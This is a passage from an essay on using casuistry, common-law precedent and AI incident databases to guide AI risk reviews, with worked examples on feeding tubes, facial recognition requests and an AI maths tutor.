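3. **Place the case in a family.** The ethicist lines up similar cases, from the clearest paradigm to the most doubtful.
4. **Judge how far the differences move the verdict.** Jonsen compares the paradigm to a billiard ball that sets others moving. Its certainty carries over to the nearest cases and weakens further along the line.

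Suppose a woman is in a persistent vegetative state, in which she sleeps and wakes but has no awareness of herself or her surroundings. She breathes on her own and receives food through a tube into her stomach. Years ago she told her family that she would never want to live like this, and they all now ask the doctors to stop the feeding.

The ethicist records under medical indications that treatment can prolong the patient's life but has no realistic prospect of restoring awareness. Her preferences are clear, though she never wrote them down. She can't experience any quality of life. The context includes a united family and some nurses who object. The maxim "respect the patient's wishes" conflicts with "never abandon a helpless person".

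Jonsen's line of cases about life support starts with brain death, because nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. It continues through the vegetative state to patients with diminished mental capacity, and disagreement grows along the way. The closest precedent for withdrawing a feeding tube is withdrawing a ventilator. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a vegetative state, to have her ventilator withdrawn. The ethicist has to ask whether a feeding tube differs from a ventilator in any way that matters.

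| Proposed difference | Why it might matter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of care | Food is something we owe to any helpless person, while a ventilator is medical treatment | Air is as basic as food, and both devices replace a bodily function that has failed |
| Cause of death | Without the tube, the patient dies of dehydration and not of her illness | Her illness took away her ability to swallow, as another illness might take away the ability to breathe |
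| Certainty of death | Some patients breathe without a ventilator, but nobody survives without food and water | Doctors also withdraw ventilators from patients who are certain to die |
| Suffering | Hunger and thirst are painful | A patient with no awareness feels neither |

By about 1990, most of the American courts and medical bodies that had considered the question treated the two alike. *Caring for Patients in Persistent Vegetative State (PVS)* (In Focus, 2005), a bulletin on health care ethics, refers to a long-standing ethical and legal consensus on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from such patients. The consensus was never unanimous. In 2004 Pope John Paul II said that tube feeding was a natural way of preserving life, not a medical act, which in effect rejects the first reply in the table.

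The bulletin appeared during the legal battle over Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose husband wanted her feeding tube removed. He said she would have refused it, but her parents disputed both this and her diagnosis. The comparison between feeding tubes and ventilators was still sound, but it couldn't settle what she had wanted or whether she was aware.

### Objections and replies

People can describe the woman's tube as supplying "food and water" or "artificial nutrition". The first phrase is likely to make them think of a carer who lets a dependent person starve, and the second of a ventilator. The philosopher John Arras, who was broadly sympathetic to casuistry, stressed this problem of "moral diagnosis" in 1991. Loretta Kopelman argued in 1994 that bias can enter when people describe a case, select paradigms for it or compare them. Each of these steps requires general views about what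 is relevant, and those views may be prejudiced.

People can also classify a case before they have examined it. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* reports a caricature of an ethicist who says, before meeting the patient, "This will be a futility case, I know exactly how to handle these!" It also recounts the philosopher Richard Zaner's complaint that Jonsen's consultant talks and classifies when he should be listening. A reviewer makes the same mistake by seeing "tutoring software" at the top of a form and turning to the last tutoring approval before reading the rest.

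Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the objection in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They prepared 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two possible recommendations. Eight physicians, two or three per case, labelled whether each recommendation promoted, violated or did not affect four values: the patient's autonomy, her benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Pairs of physicians who labelled the same case agreed on only 59% of the labels. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought a value was at stake and the other did not. These physicians were reading the same short description of the case, whereas in a hospital or a company somebody first has to decide what the description includes.

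Casuists can reply that applying principles also depends on how a case is described, since somebody has to say what the harm is before anyone can apply "do no harm". Jonsen's four topics make omissions easier to spot, such as a blank space under "patient preferences". These replies show that casuistry is no worse than its rivals, but the description of a case can still be slanted. In a hospital, relatives and nurses can at least correct a slanted account, whereas the description of an AI project often comes from the team that wants to launch it.

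Another objection is that casuistry preserves the prejudices of its time. In a survey Donald Oken published in 1961, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. A casuist who consulted the accepted cases of 1961 would have found plenty of support for withholding the diagnosis.

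Jonsen and Toulmin could cite the history of lending to show that casuists can correct their own paradigms. The medieval Church condemned charging interest, but casuists examined cases in which a lender had lost a profit or risked his capital, and gradually accepted some payment. But the correction took centuries and depended on lenders being able to bring their cases forward, whereas patients who did not know they had cancer could hardly complain that nobody had told them.

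Some critics doubt that cases alone can decide between rival paradigms. They include Tom Tomlinson, as well as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote the leading textbook on principles in medical ethics. Suppose a pupil tells the maths tutor that her father hits her. A school counsellor who heard this would have to pass it on. A teacher who secretly read a pupil's diary and repeated its contents would normally be doing wrong. Both paradigms are clear, but they support opposite answers about whether the tutor should report what the pupil said. To choose between them, the reviewer seems to need a general view, such as that a child's safety matters more than her privacy when the danger is serious.

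Jonsen's answer relied on practical wisdom, the trained ability to see which maxim should govern in a given case. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* objects that practical wisdom also requires a view of which goods are at stake, and that people who disagree about those goods are unlikely to reach consensus by studying cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, Jonsen later accepted that principles can help justify a verdict, and Beauchamp and Childress came to accept that casuistry has an important role in forming and applying principles.

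The philosopher Carson Strong gave a more procedural answer. For each option, the ethicist finds a paradigm case in which that option would clearly be right. She then lists the factors that separate the paradigms and uses them to judge which one the new case most resembles. For the tutor, the factors might include how serious the danger is and whether the pupil expected anyone to read her words. A report of violence at home would then be closer to the counsellor's case, and a remark that she dreads her teacher would be closer to the diary case. Others can see the grounds for the decision and challenge them. The method gives the reviewer no guidance when the factors conflict, for instance if a pupil reveals a serious danger after the tutor has promised her secrecy. I think most of the remaining dispute is about that kind of case.

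### Whether people agree about the same case

In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking published a survey of people attending the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, most of whom sat on ethics committees or worked as ethics consultants. The survey described a patient in a persistent vegetative state in seven versions, which differed in what the patient's advance directive (written instructions for future treatment) said and what the family wanted. When the directive said to stop treatment and the family wanted the same, 93% of respondents recommended stopping all life-prolonging treatment. Respondents reached no general agreement on the other six versions. No respondent followed the directive every time, and their recommendations varied partly with whether they would want such treatment themselves.

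This pattern fits Jonsen's account, in which people agree about the paradigm and disagree as cases move away from it. But changing the wishes of the patient or the family was enough to divide specialists, even though the diagnosis was the same in all seven versions. Fox and Stocking did not ask anyone to use Jonsen's method, so the survey can't show whether it would have increased agreement among the specialists.

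Later studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on which cases people receive. Chandak and colleagues deliberately built 50 dilemmas in which important values conflict, and had 25 physicians choose between two recommendations for each. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.244, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 17 physicians chose the same recommendation.

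Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, found much more agreement. Five physicians answered yes or no to 44 questions about patient autonomy, with a kappa of 0.77. One question was whether a surgeon could perform non-emergency surgery on a nine-year-old's broken elbow when a teacher had brought her to hospital. Doctors' standard answer is to get a parent's consent first. The participants in both studies were physicians, not ethics consultants, but the contrast again suggests that people agree when a case is close to a settled one.

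Ethics consultants also draw on different authorities. In a survey by Turner, Brummett and Salter, *On What Grounds?* (2025), 95 consultants and educators named the references they used in their work. Kusterbeck, a journalist who interviewed Turner, reports that the respondents named 451 references, 315 of which were named by only one person. This does not prove that the consultants would give different advice, since different textbooks can make the same point. However, two of the most cited references, both statements from professional societies, define potentially inappropriate treatment differently, and a consultant could use them to support different recommendations about the same patient.

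### What carries over to AI review

The fixed list of topics is the easiest part of casuistry to borrow. A reviewer of the maths tutor could record what it does for pupils' mathematics, what pupils and parents have agreed to, how it may affect pupils' lives outside lessons, and what the school and the law require. If the company had never asked pupils whether they wanted the tutor to remember them, the reviewer would notice the omission before looking for a precedent.

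Paradigm cases are harder to find in AI risk assessment than in clinical ethics. The consensus on feeding tubes came after years of public argument among courts, doctors, churches and families. An AI company's approval may reflect the judgement of a few reviewers and may never have been examined by anyone outside the company. Company policy can require colleagues to follow such a decision even though it is not a paradigm case in the casuist's sense.

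Even a real paradigm case can become outdated. Officials who decide whether a health service should pay for a treatment sometimes compare it with treatments they have already ruled on. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* warns that the values behind those decisions may have since changed. Microsoft's change of policy on memory could similarly make an earlier AI approval outdated.

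Language models could make unsettled questions look settled. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models each clinical dilemma ten times. Most of the models nearly always repeated their first choice, and they were no more likely to change their answers on the cases that divided physicians. A company that asked one model to compare new projects with old ones might get very consistent verdicts and conclude that the answers were clear.

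A more basic difference is that casuists ask what is permissible, usually with a fair idea of what each option will lead to, while an AI assessor often has to work out what will happen. Karen Ann Quinlan's case shows that these are separate questions. Her doctors expected her to die soon after they removed the ventilator, but she breathed on her own and lived another nine years, until 1985, fed through a tube that her parents never asked anyone to remove. The doctors' error did not show that the court had been wrong to let her father decide.

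A reviewer's approval of the maths tutor depends on her forecast of how pupils will use it. If she expected them to type only about mathematics and they began to confide in the tutor, her approval would lose its basis. Agreement among reviewers would not have protected her, since they could all have made the same wrong guess. The surveys of ethicists and physicians can't show how common such mistakes are, because they covered what should be done for a patient and did not compare forecasts with outcomes.

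Casuistry therefore helps little in predicting whether pupils will confide in the tutor. It becomes more useful once the company has tested the tutor with pupils and found that they confide in it. The reviewer can then compare the tutor with the counsellor and the diary to work out who should be able to read what pupils write, and what the tutor should tell them beforehand.

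## Precedent in law: holdings, distinctions and reversals

Judges in common law countries, such as England and the United States, often have to follow decisions they disagree with, whereas a casuist can stop using an earlier verdict after deciding it was wrong. Common law courts have developed rules about which part of an old decision binds later judges, when a judge may decline to follow it, and who can overrule it. Google and Microsoft both describe consulting past decisions when they review AI projects, but neither company's published account includes such rules.

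### What binds in a past decision

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the philosopher of law Grant Lamond explains that a typical judgment contains the facts, the disputed question of law, the judge's reasoning, a ruling on the question and the result for the parties. The *holding*, or *ratio decidendi*, is the ruling together with the facts on which it depends. Other remarks in the judgment, known as *obiter dicta*, may influence later judges but don't bind them.

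Suppose a company's reviewers approved a maths tutor because it deleted every session when the pupil logged off, and added that a version with memory would probably be fine too. Their holding covers only tutors that delete their sessions. The comment about memory is a passing remark on a product that nobody had proposed or examined, but someone later reviewing a tutor with memory might well find that comment first when searching the company's records for "memory".

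Lawyers often disagree about how general a holding is. In one case, a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even without a contract between them. The holding might have covered drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lamond advises reading the whole judgment, because the court's reasoning usually fits one level of generality better than the others. An AI risk reviewer can't do this if the only record of an earlier case is the line "chatbot for teenagers, approved".

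Even when a new case falls within the holding, a judge may *distinguish* it. Lamond gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property that he holds for somebody else. The recipient paid nothing, though she acted in good faith, and the court orders her to return it. In a later case, another recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it because she relied on the gift. Its ruling has to meet two formal conditions:

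- It must retain all the factors in the earlier holding and add at least one more.
- It must be consistent with the result of the earlier case.

Lamond adds that a court cannot distinguish a case by pointing to a fact that was also present in the earlier one. The first recipient also acted in good faith, so a judge who let the second recipient keep the property because of good faith would imply that the earlier court was wrong.

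A judge needs the power to *overrule* an earlier decision to say openly that it was wrong. Overruling ends the decision's authority over later cases, whereas in a reversal on appeal a higher court changes the result for the same parties. Lower courts cannot overrule higher courts' decisions but can distinguish them. Courts that can overrule their own decisions usually want a stronger reason than disagreement, such as the earlier decision being plainly wrong.

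Lamond rejects the argument that fairness requires judges to repeat past mistakes, since one person's bad luck in court is no reason to treat the next person badly. He finds a better justification for following precedent in what he calls replicability. If judges follow past decisions, people can predict how the law will treat them, even when judges disagree about what is right. Consistent reviews help product teams in the same way, but that benefit is no reason to keep relying on a mistaken forecast of what pupils will do.

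### Following a precedent and arguing by analogy

When a new case falls outside the holding, a lawyer can still argue from the earlier case by *analogy*. An analogy gives the judge a reason, strong or weak, to decide the new case the same way, but does not bind her. Whether two things are analogous depends on the question. In Lamond's example, knives are like guns if the question is about weapons and like teaspoons if it is about cutlery.

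Courts don't have to extend a decision whose reasons they find unconvincing. Under an old common law rule, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, people increasingly saw the rule as indefensible, and Lamond notes that nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. A reviewer who doubts an old approval can confine it to the product it covered, even if she has no power to withdraw it.

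Edward Levi, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948), argued that a legal rule changes as judges compare cases. One of his examples concerns people injured by products they had not bought directly from the manufacturer. In 1852 a New York court allowed a woman to sue the maker of a mislabelled poison, because poison is dangerous to human life. Later courts also allowed claims over a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn, but not over a steam boiler or a faulty wheel on a circular saw. In 1916 the state's highest court extended liability to the maker of a car with a defective wheel. By then, the test was whether a product would be dangerous if made carelessly, rather than whether it belonged to a dangerous type.

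Critics of analogy object that nobody can decide whether an urn is more like a poison or a boiler without already having a rule about what matters. In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the psychologist Barbara Spellman replied that people with enough training often see the relevant likeness without first working out a rule. This fits the finding that advanced physics students sorted problems by principle.

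It is less clear that AI reviewers can develop this skill. Physics students find out whether their answers are right, and law students read hundreds of decisions that show which similarities between cases other lawyers accept. AI reviewers have far fewer published decisions to learn from, and they may never hear how the deployments they approved turned out.

### Horty's model of precedent

In 2011 the philosopher John Horty published a formal model of how precedents constrain later courts. It treats each case as a set of factors, each of which favours one side. The court chooses a winner and gives a reason, which consists of some or all of the factors on the winning side. The decision then establishes a priority:

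losing side's factors < winning side's reason

The sign < means "carries less weight than". The priority also applies to any smaller set of the losing factors and to any larger set of winning factors that includes the reason. A later court can decide as it likes, as long as its decision does not contradict a priority already on record.

In the trust example, the first decision establishes this priority:

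{power to transfer, good faith} < {trust property, breach of trust, no payment}

The second recipient can also point to her reliance on the gift. No court has weighed that factor, so the judge is free to decide for either side. If the judge decides for the recipient because of the reliance, the two decisions are consistent. If the judge gives good faith alone as the reason, the decision ranks good faith above the three factors that outweighed it in the first case, which the model does not allow. Horty proved that his model gives courts the same freedom as the two formal conditions on distinguishing.

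Under the model, an earlier approval requires reviewers to approve a new project only if the new project has every factor they relied on before and no new factor against it. Suppose they approved the earlier maths tutor despite the risk of wrong answers. The new tutor carries the same risk but also stores what pupils confide, so the reviewers are free to refuse it.

Refusals work the same way in the model, so any new factor in a project's favour frees reviewers from an earlier refusal. The model therefore does not reflect that clearance needs more evidence than refusal. A determined reviewer can nearly always find some difference between cases, and the model does not help reviewers choose the factors or judge whether a new one is important enough to change the result.

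### Three requests for facial recognition

Microsoft has published one set of decisions in enough detail to test the model on them. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A working group of specialists considered each use separately.

It refused the use in traffic stops as premature because it believed neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to limit the harm from the system's mistakes. Microsoft also says that identifying people in uncontrolled environments can lead to wrongful arrests, and that studies have found more mistakes with women and minorities. The company explained the problems to the agency, which dropped the idea.

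The group allowed both prison uses as a limited trial. It required human control over the system, regular feedback between Microsoft and the agency, and training for staff. The agency also had to return to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

The decisions might be represented as follows. The list of factors is partly interpretation, because Microsoft explains the refusal more fully than the approval.

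| Factor | Favours | Traffic stops | Prison uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicker identity checks | Allowing | Yes | Yes |
| Human control, feedback and training | Allowing | Not stated | Yes |
| Uncontrolled setting | Refusing | Yes | No |
| Mistakes can lead to wrongful arrest | Refusing | Yes | No |
| More mistakes with women and minorities | Refusing | Yes | Yes |

The customer and the general technology were the same throughout, so neither can explain the different answers. Nor can the uneven error rates, which would affect prisoners as well as drivers. The distinction depends on the setting, what a mistake could lead to, and perhaps the safeguards. In Horty's terms, the two priorities are:

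{quicker checks} < {uncontrolled setting, wrongful arrest}

{uneven mistakes} < {quicker checks, safeguards}

Suppose the agency makes a fourth request, to compare the faces of prison visitors with a list of wanted people. The setting is controlled and the same safeguards apply, but a mistake could lead to a visitor's arrest. Neither the refusal nor the approval settles this request, because the reviewers refused partly on the grounds that the setting was uncontrolled, and when they gave approval they had not weighed the safeguards against the risk of wrongful arrest. They would have to make a fresh judgement, and the agency could not start in the meantime, since it had agreed to come back to them about any new use.

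If the fourth request were instead for officers to use the system on foot patrol, with all the safeguards from the prison, the answer would depend on whether the group had considered those safeguards for traffic stops. If it had not, they would be a new factor and the reviewers could allow the patrols, but if it had considered them and found them inadequate, the reviewers would have to refuse. The group's remark about limiting harm suggests that it considered some safeguards, but Microsoft does not specify which.

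The scope of the refusal is also uncertain. The agency asked to check drivers' identities, which could mean comparing a driver's face with their licence photo. Microsoft describes the refused use as identifying "persons of interest", which could mean searching for the face in a long list. These tasks carry different risks, and refusing the search would not necessarily mean refusing the comparison.

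The word "premature" also suggests that the agency could try again once the technology improves. A later policy change could rule that out or withdraw the approval. In June 2020, Microsoft announced that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law regulated it. Microsoft's account of the three requests does not give the date of the decisions or the agency's country, so another reviewer could not tell from it whether the decisions still apply.

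### Whether single cases make bad rules

A reviewer who gives a reason for approving one project also makes a rule of sorts, because the same reason will apply to other projects. Common lawyers have traditionally thought that a real dispute helps judges make good rules by showing them how a rule works in practice. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argued that a real dispute may instead make it harder to write a good rule. The judge has to imagine the whole range of future cases, and the one in front of her is likely to seem more typical than it is.

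Schauer based this on research into judgement. People who have just experienced a hurricane tend to overestimate the chance of another, because the example comes easily to mind. A first example can also keep influencing people's estimates after a warning about it. Judges have a further difficulty, since they must decide the dispute as well as learn from it. They want the right result for the people in court, and may choose whichever rule produces it most directly.

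One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court ruled that public officials could win such cases only if the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Schauer doubts that the Court would have protected the press so strongly if its first major libel case had been an ordinary one, and points out that no other country adopted the rule in the next 40 years. He does not claim the rule is wrong. He also admits that he may have made the same mistake he attributes to judges by picking unrepresentative examples.

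Later cases may not correct the rule quickly. People seldom go to court over a question that an earlier decision has clearly answered, even if the answer was bad. When they do, the case is often one in which the rule works poorly, so judges may start adjusting a rule that gives the right result 99% of the time. Schauer's argument is simplest when a single event prompts a rule, which he says happens in private associations and administrative agencies.

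This could easily happen in a company too. Suppose the first product with memory that reviewers see is a language app that adults use to practise verbs. They approve it and write that memory is acceptable if users can delete their data. The developers of the maths tutor then add a delete button and cite the rule, although the reviewers did not have in mind a 13-year-old who has just told the tutor that her parents are separating when they wrote it.

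Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), largely accepts this account of judges' weaknesses and adds others. He describes an experiment in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board. The decision depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. People who read good things about the defendant's character tended to decide in his favour, and they also changed their view of the analogy to fit that decision. A reviewer who likes a product team might likewise come to see the maths tutor as more similar to the products she has already approved.

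Rachlinski replies that courts as a whole can do better than a single judge. Appeal judges are further from the emotion of the trial. Courts in different states try different rules, and lawyers can compare the results. Judges also see the same problem from different sides. In one case a consumer may sue a lender over a misleading credit card offer, and in another a lender may sue a consumer who has not paid. Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), argued that following precedent and comparing cases also correct some judicial biases.

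Legislatures can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a law on abandoned waste sites that Rachlinski thinks was too closely tailored to Love Canal. It required cleanup standards that made sense for a residential area but were wasteful on empty land. A court could have ordered the polluter to stop or pay damages, but could not have designed a national programme around one disaster.

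Rachlinski makes an exception for the US Supreme Court, which has no higher court to reverse it and no equal whose decisions it can compare with its own. A company's senior review board is in much the same position, and if other companies keep their decisions private, it cannot learn from them either. Schauer suggests that courts either wait until they have seen several cases before making a broad rule or decide the first ones on narrow grounds, and this advice would suit such a board. The reviewers of the language app could have approved it for adults practising grammar and left other uses of memory for later.

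### Experiments on judges

All these arguments assume that precedents affect what judges decide. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested this by giving 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They randomly varied which version of a weak precedent each judge received and how the case described the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics.

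Spamann and Klöhn found that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendants' characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and did not mention those characteristics. With only 32 judges, the study could have missed a modest effect of the precedent, but the gap between the decisions and the reasons is still striking.

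*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The precedent disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. The researchers also varied two irrelevant details, how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the case papers suggested a short, medium or long sentence. The precedent's effect was barely detectable, and was estimated to be smaller than the effects of the irrelevant details. Judges from common law countries did not follow precedent noticeably more than the others.

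In a third experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no sign that sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the applicable law did.

These results don't show that judges ignore binding precedent, because the 2016 precedent was deliberately weak and the 2021 one came from a court of equal rank, which could not reverse the decision. The judges also knew that nobody would go to prison or appeal. But the conditions resemble those of a company reviewer, who usually has limited time and no court above her. A company could run a similar test by giving reviewers the same invented project with different past cases attached. If approvals did not change with the cases, the precedents that reviewers cite in their reports would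 be a poor guide to their reasons.

### Case law for AI behaviour

Some researchers have set out to build a body of precedent for AI. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes one for how a chatbot should answer questions, starting with requests for legal advice. Kevin Feng and colleagues collected 33 initial questions, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data asked what his legal strategy should include.

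In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate, from refusing to answer to giving specific facts, and explained what their choice depended on. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether children played its games and what data it collected. A project poster for *Case Repositories* reports 28 such considerations, or "dimensions", across the workshops. These dimensions function much like the factors in Horty's model.

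The researchers then had GPT-4 write variants of each question that differed along one dimension, such as whether the game's advertisers collected no data or collected data and shared it with the company. Members of the public would rate possible answers to each variant for appropriateness and harm, and correct any unrealistic details. The rated cases could then serve as precedents for a chatbot.

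Changing one detail at a time helps reviewers find out what a holding depends on. Reviewers of the maths tutor could ask whether they would still approve it if teachers could read the conversations, or if the tutor deleted them every week. If Microsoft had recorded its group's answers to a few questions like these, the fourth request would be much easier to decide.

A later paper from the project, by Inyoung Cheong and colleagues in 2024, grouped the experts' considerations under four headings: the user, the question, the AI system's abilities and the effects on society. The experts generally wanted chatbots to help people work out what to ask and find relevant information, instead of giving a definite legal opinion. These findings describe what lawyers think is appropriate, and do not show that a chatbot with a library of precedents behaves better than one with written rules. Feng and colleagues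 also left open what a chatbot should do with a question unlike any case in the repository.

### What courts have that AI case libraries lack

A system of legal precedent includes both past decisions and the procedures courts use to expose weak comparisons and remove bad decisions. AI case libraries lack most of these procedures.

| Feature of courts | What it makes possible | Usual position in AI |
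|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Outsiders can check which facts mattered | Companies publish few reviews, and incident reports describe harms without ruling on them |
| Opposing parties | Somebody has an interest in attacking a bad comparison | The project team supplies many of the facts, and often nobody represents the people affected |
| Appeal | Judges further from the case can correct the result | Staff can refer a hard case upwards, but the people affected can rarely challenge an approval |
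| Overruling | A bad decision loses its authority over later cases | An old approval may stay in the library with no sign that anything has changed |

Company reviewers could imitate some of this with little effort. One reviewer could argue against the proposed precedent, as a lawyer for the pupils might, by looking for differences between the maths tutor and the approved product. A full hearing for each of several hundred projects a year would be impractical, but a reviewer could spend half an hour arguing against each of the few approvals that rest mainly on an earlier case.

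Marking decisions that no longer stand would be easier still. Since the 1870s, American lawyers have used indexes, first printed and now electronic, to check whether a later court has reversed, overruled or distinguished a case before they rely on it. A company could add the same kind of information to its library. If the earlier tutor turned out to keep the sessions it was supposed to delete, anyone who found its approval would then see that the reviewers had relied on a false assumption.

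## Harms that a case library does not record

A company can mark an old approval as mistaken only if somebody discovers the mistake. Many harms from AI systems never reach a case library, and those that do are not a random sample. These gaps matter most when an assessor wants to clear a deployment because a search found no record of harm.

### How a harm reaches a library

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages. Suppose a pupil tells an AI maths tutor that her parents are separating. A teacher reads the log and mentions it to a colleague, a classmate overhears, and other pupils tease her for months. Her case could drop out at any of the six stages and never reach the database.

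| Stage | What has to happen | How the pupil's case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | She goes quiet, and her parents blame the separation |
| Attribution | Somebody connects it with the AI system | She assumes that a friend repeated her secret |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The school deletes the tutor's logs each summer |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The school settles the parents' complaint in private |
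| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local paper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors see a dispute about a teacher, not about AI |

The losses compound across the six stages. If half the harms got through each one, only 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, would enter the database. These numbers are invented, and the real rate must vary widely between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues think a database is most likely to include a sudden, dramatic harm that obviously involved AI and happened to an articulate English speaker. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Its owner eventually replaces it, and nobody describes the pattern.

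Slow harms are especially likely to be left out, because the main databases define an incident as a single event. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the examples of students who rely too much on AI and companion chatbots that damage people's relationships. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds growing dependence and subtle persuasion. It also found that every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, rather than from a child. The harms that most concern an assessor of the maths tutor are therefore among the least likely to appear in the databases.

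Other harms go unrecorded because the people who know about them keep them secret. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find while building and testing a system, and that people who use AI at work or college without permission tend to hide it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse a developer's internal records, however thorough those may be.

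Averted harms rarely become news either. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but somebody has to report them. If a tester finds that the tutor shows one pupil another pupil's conversations, and engineers fix the fault before launch, probably only the company will know. Assessors elsewhere then miss the warning and don't learn which check caught the problem.

### What the press covers

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers who send in reports, mostly news articles. Mengesha and colleagues count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. The contents therefore depend partly on what journalists find interesting and what a fairly small group of people reads.

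*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, warns that incident databases overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. If the maths tutor comes from a small firm that nobody writes about, a search for the firm's name will probably find nothing, even if its products have caused harm.

Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI, from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and labelled each with every kind of failure that had contributed to it. Malicious use, such as deepfake fraud, contributed to 198, and false statements by the AI system to 56. Only six involved a plausible use that the developer had failed to anticipate. Harm from pupils confiding in an AI maths tutor might fall into this category. The low count doesn't show that such harm is rare, because it is harder for reporters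 to notice. A deepfake of a politician is newsworthy in itself, but a reporter would have to know a good deal about a tutor's design and its pupils to notice that they were confiding in it.

Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system. Li and colleagues caution that harms that build up slowly, such as isolation or dependence, may fall largely on users. Someone who relied on the databases could therefore be wrong about who is most at risk and how they are harmed.

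Hoffmann has a similar concern about what she calls integration harm, which is unintended harm that results simply from deploying a system in a particular setting. She suspects that the AI Incident Database underrepresents this harm compared with deliberate misuse because it is less spectacular.

Press reports also leave out much of what an assessor needs to know about the incidents they do cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, each with between one and 58 reports. Since the beginning of 2023, the database's editors have tagged public responses from the companies or people who built or ran the systems, but only 5.8% of new incidents have such a response. For the rest, an assessor usually has to infer the cause from accounts by people who could not see inside the system.

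### Why a list of harms has no base rate

Even a complete list of harms gives no base rate, because it leaves out the deployments in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a library contains 50 incidents involving tutoring software, and the software had a memory in 40 of them. To judge whether memory is linked to incidents, an assessor also needs to know what share of all tutoring products have one, which the library does not record. If the share is 80%, products with a memory appear in the library in proportion to their numbers. If it is only 20%, they appear 16 times as often as the others, relative to their numbers.

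Trends are misleading for the same reason. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought its support over them. They searched the AI Incident Database for matching incidents and separately estimated the number of conversations from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

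| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of incidents rose sixfold while the estimated share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. Chatbots had probably become safer per conversation, but so many more people were using them that the total number of harmful responses still rose. Someone who looked only at the database might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

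The estimates are rough. They assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also apply failure rates from especially difficult conversations to all the relevant ones, which probably makes the totals too high. The two incidents from 2024 are not directly comparable to the 2.4 million conversations, because both incidents were suicides, while most of the harmful responses may have led to no injury. Still, nobody could have inferred from two database entries that the problem might involve millions of conversations.

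Changes in public interest also make trends in recorded incidents harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that people report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, but that journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as the technology becomes routine. The paper says the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the number of recorded incidents could level off while the harm continued to grow.

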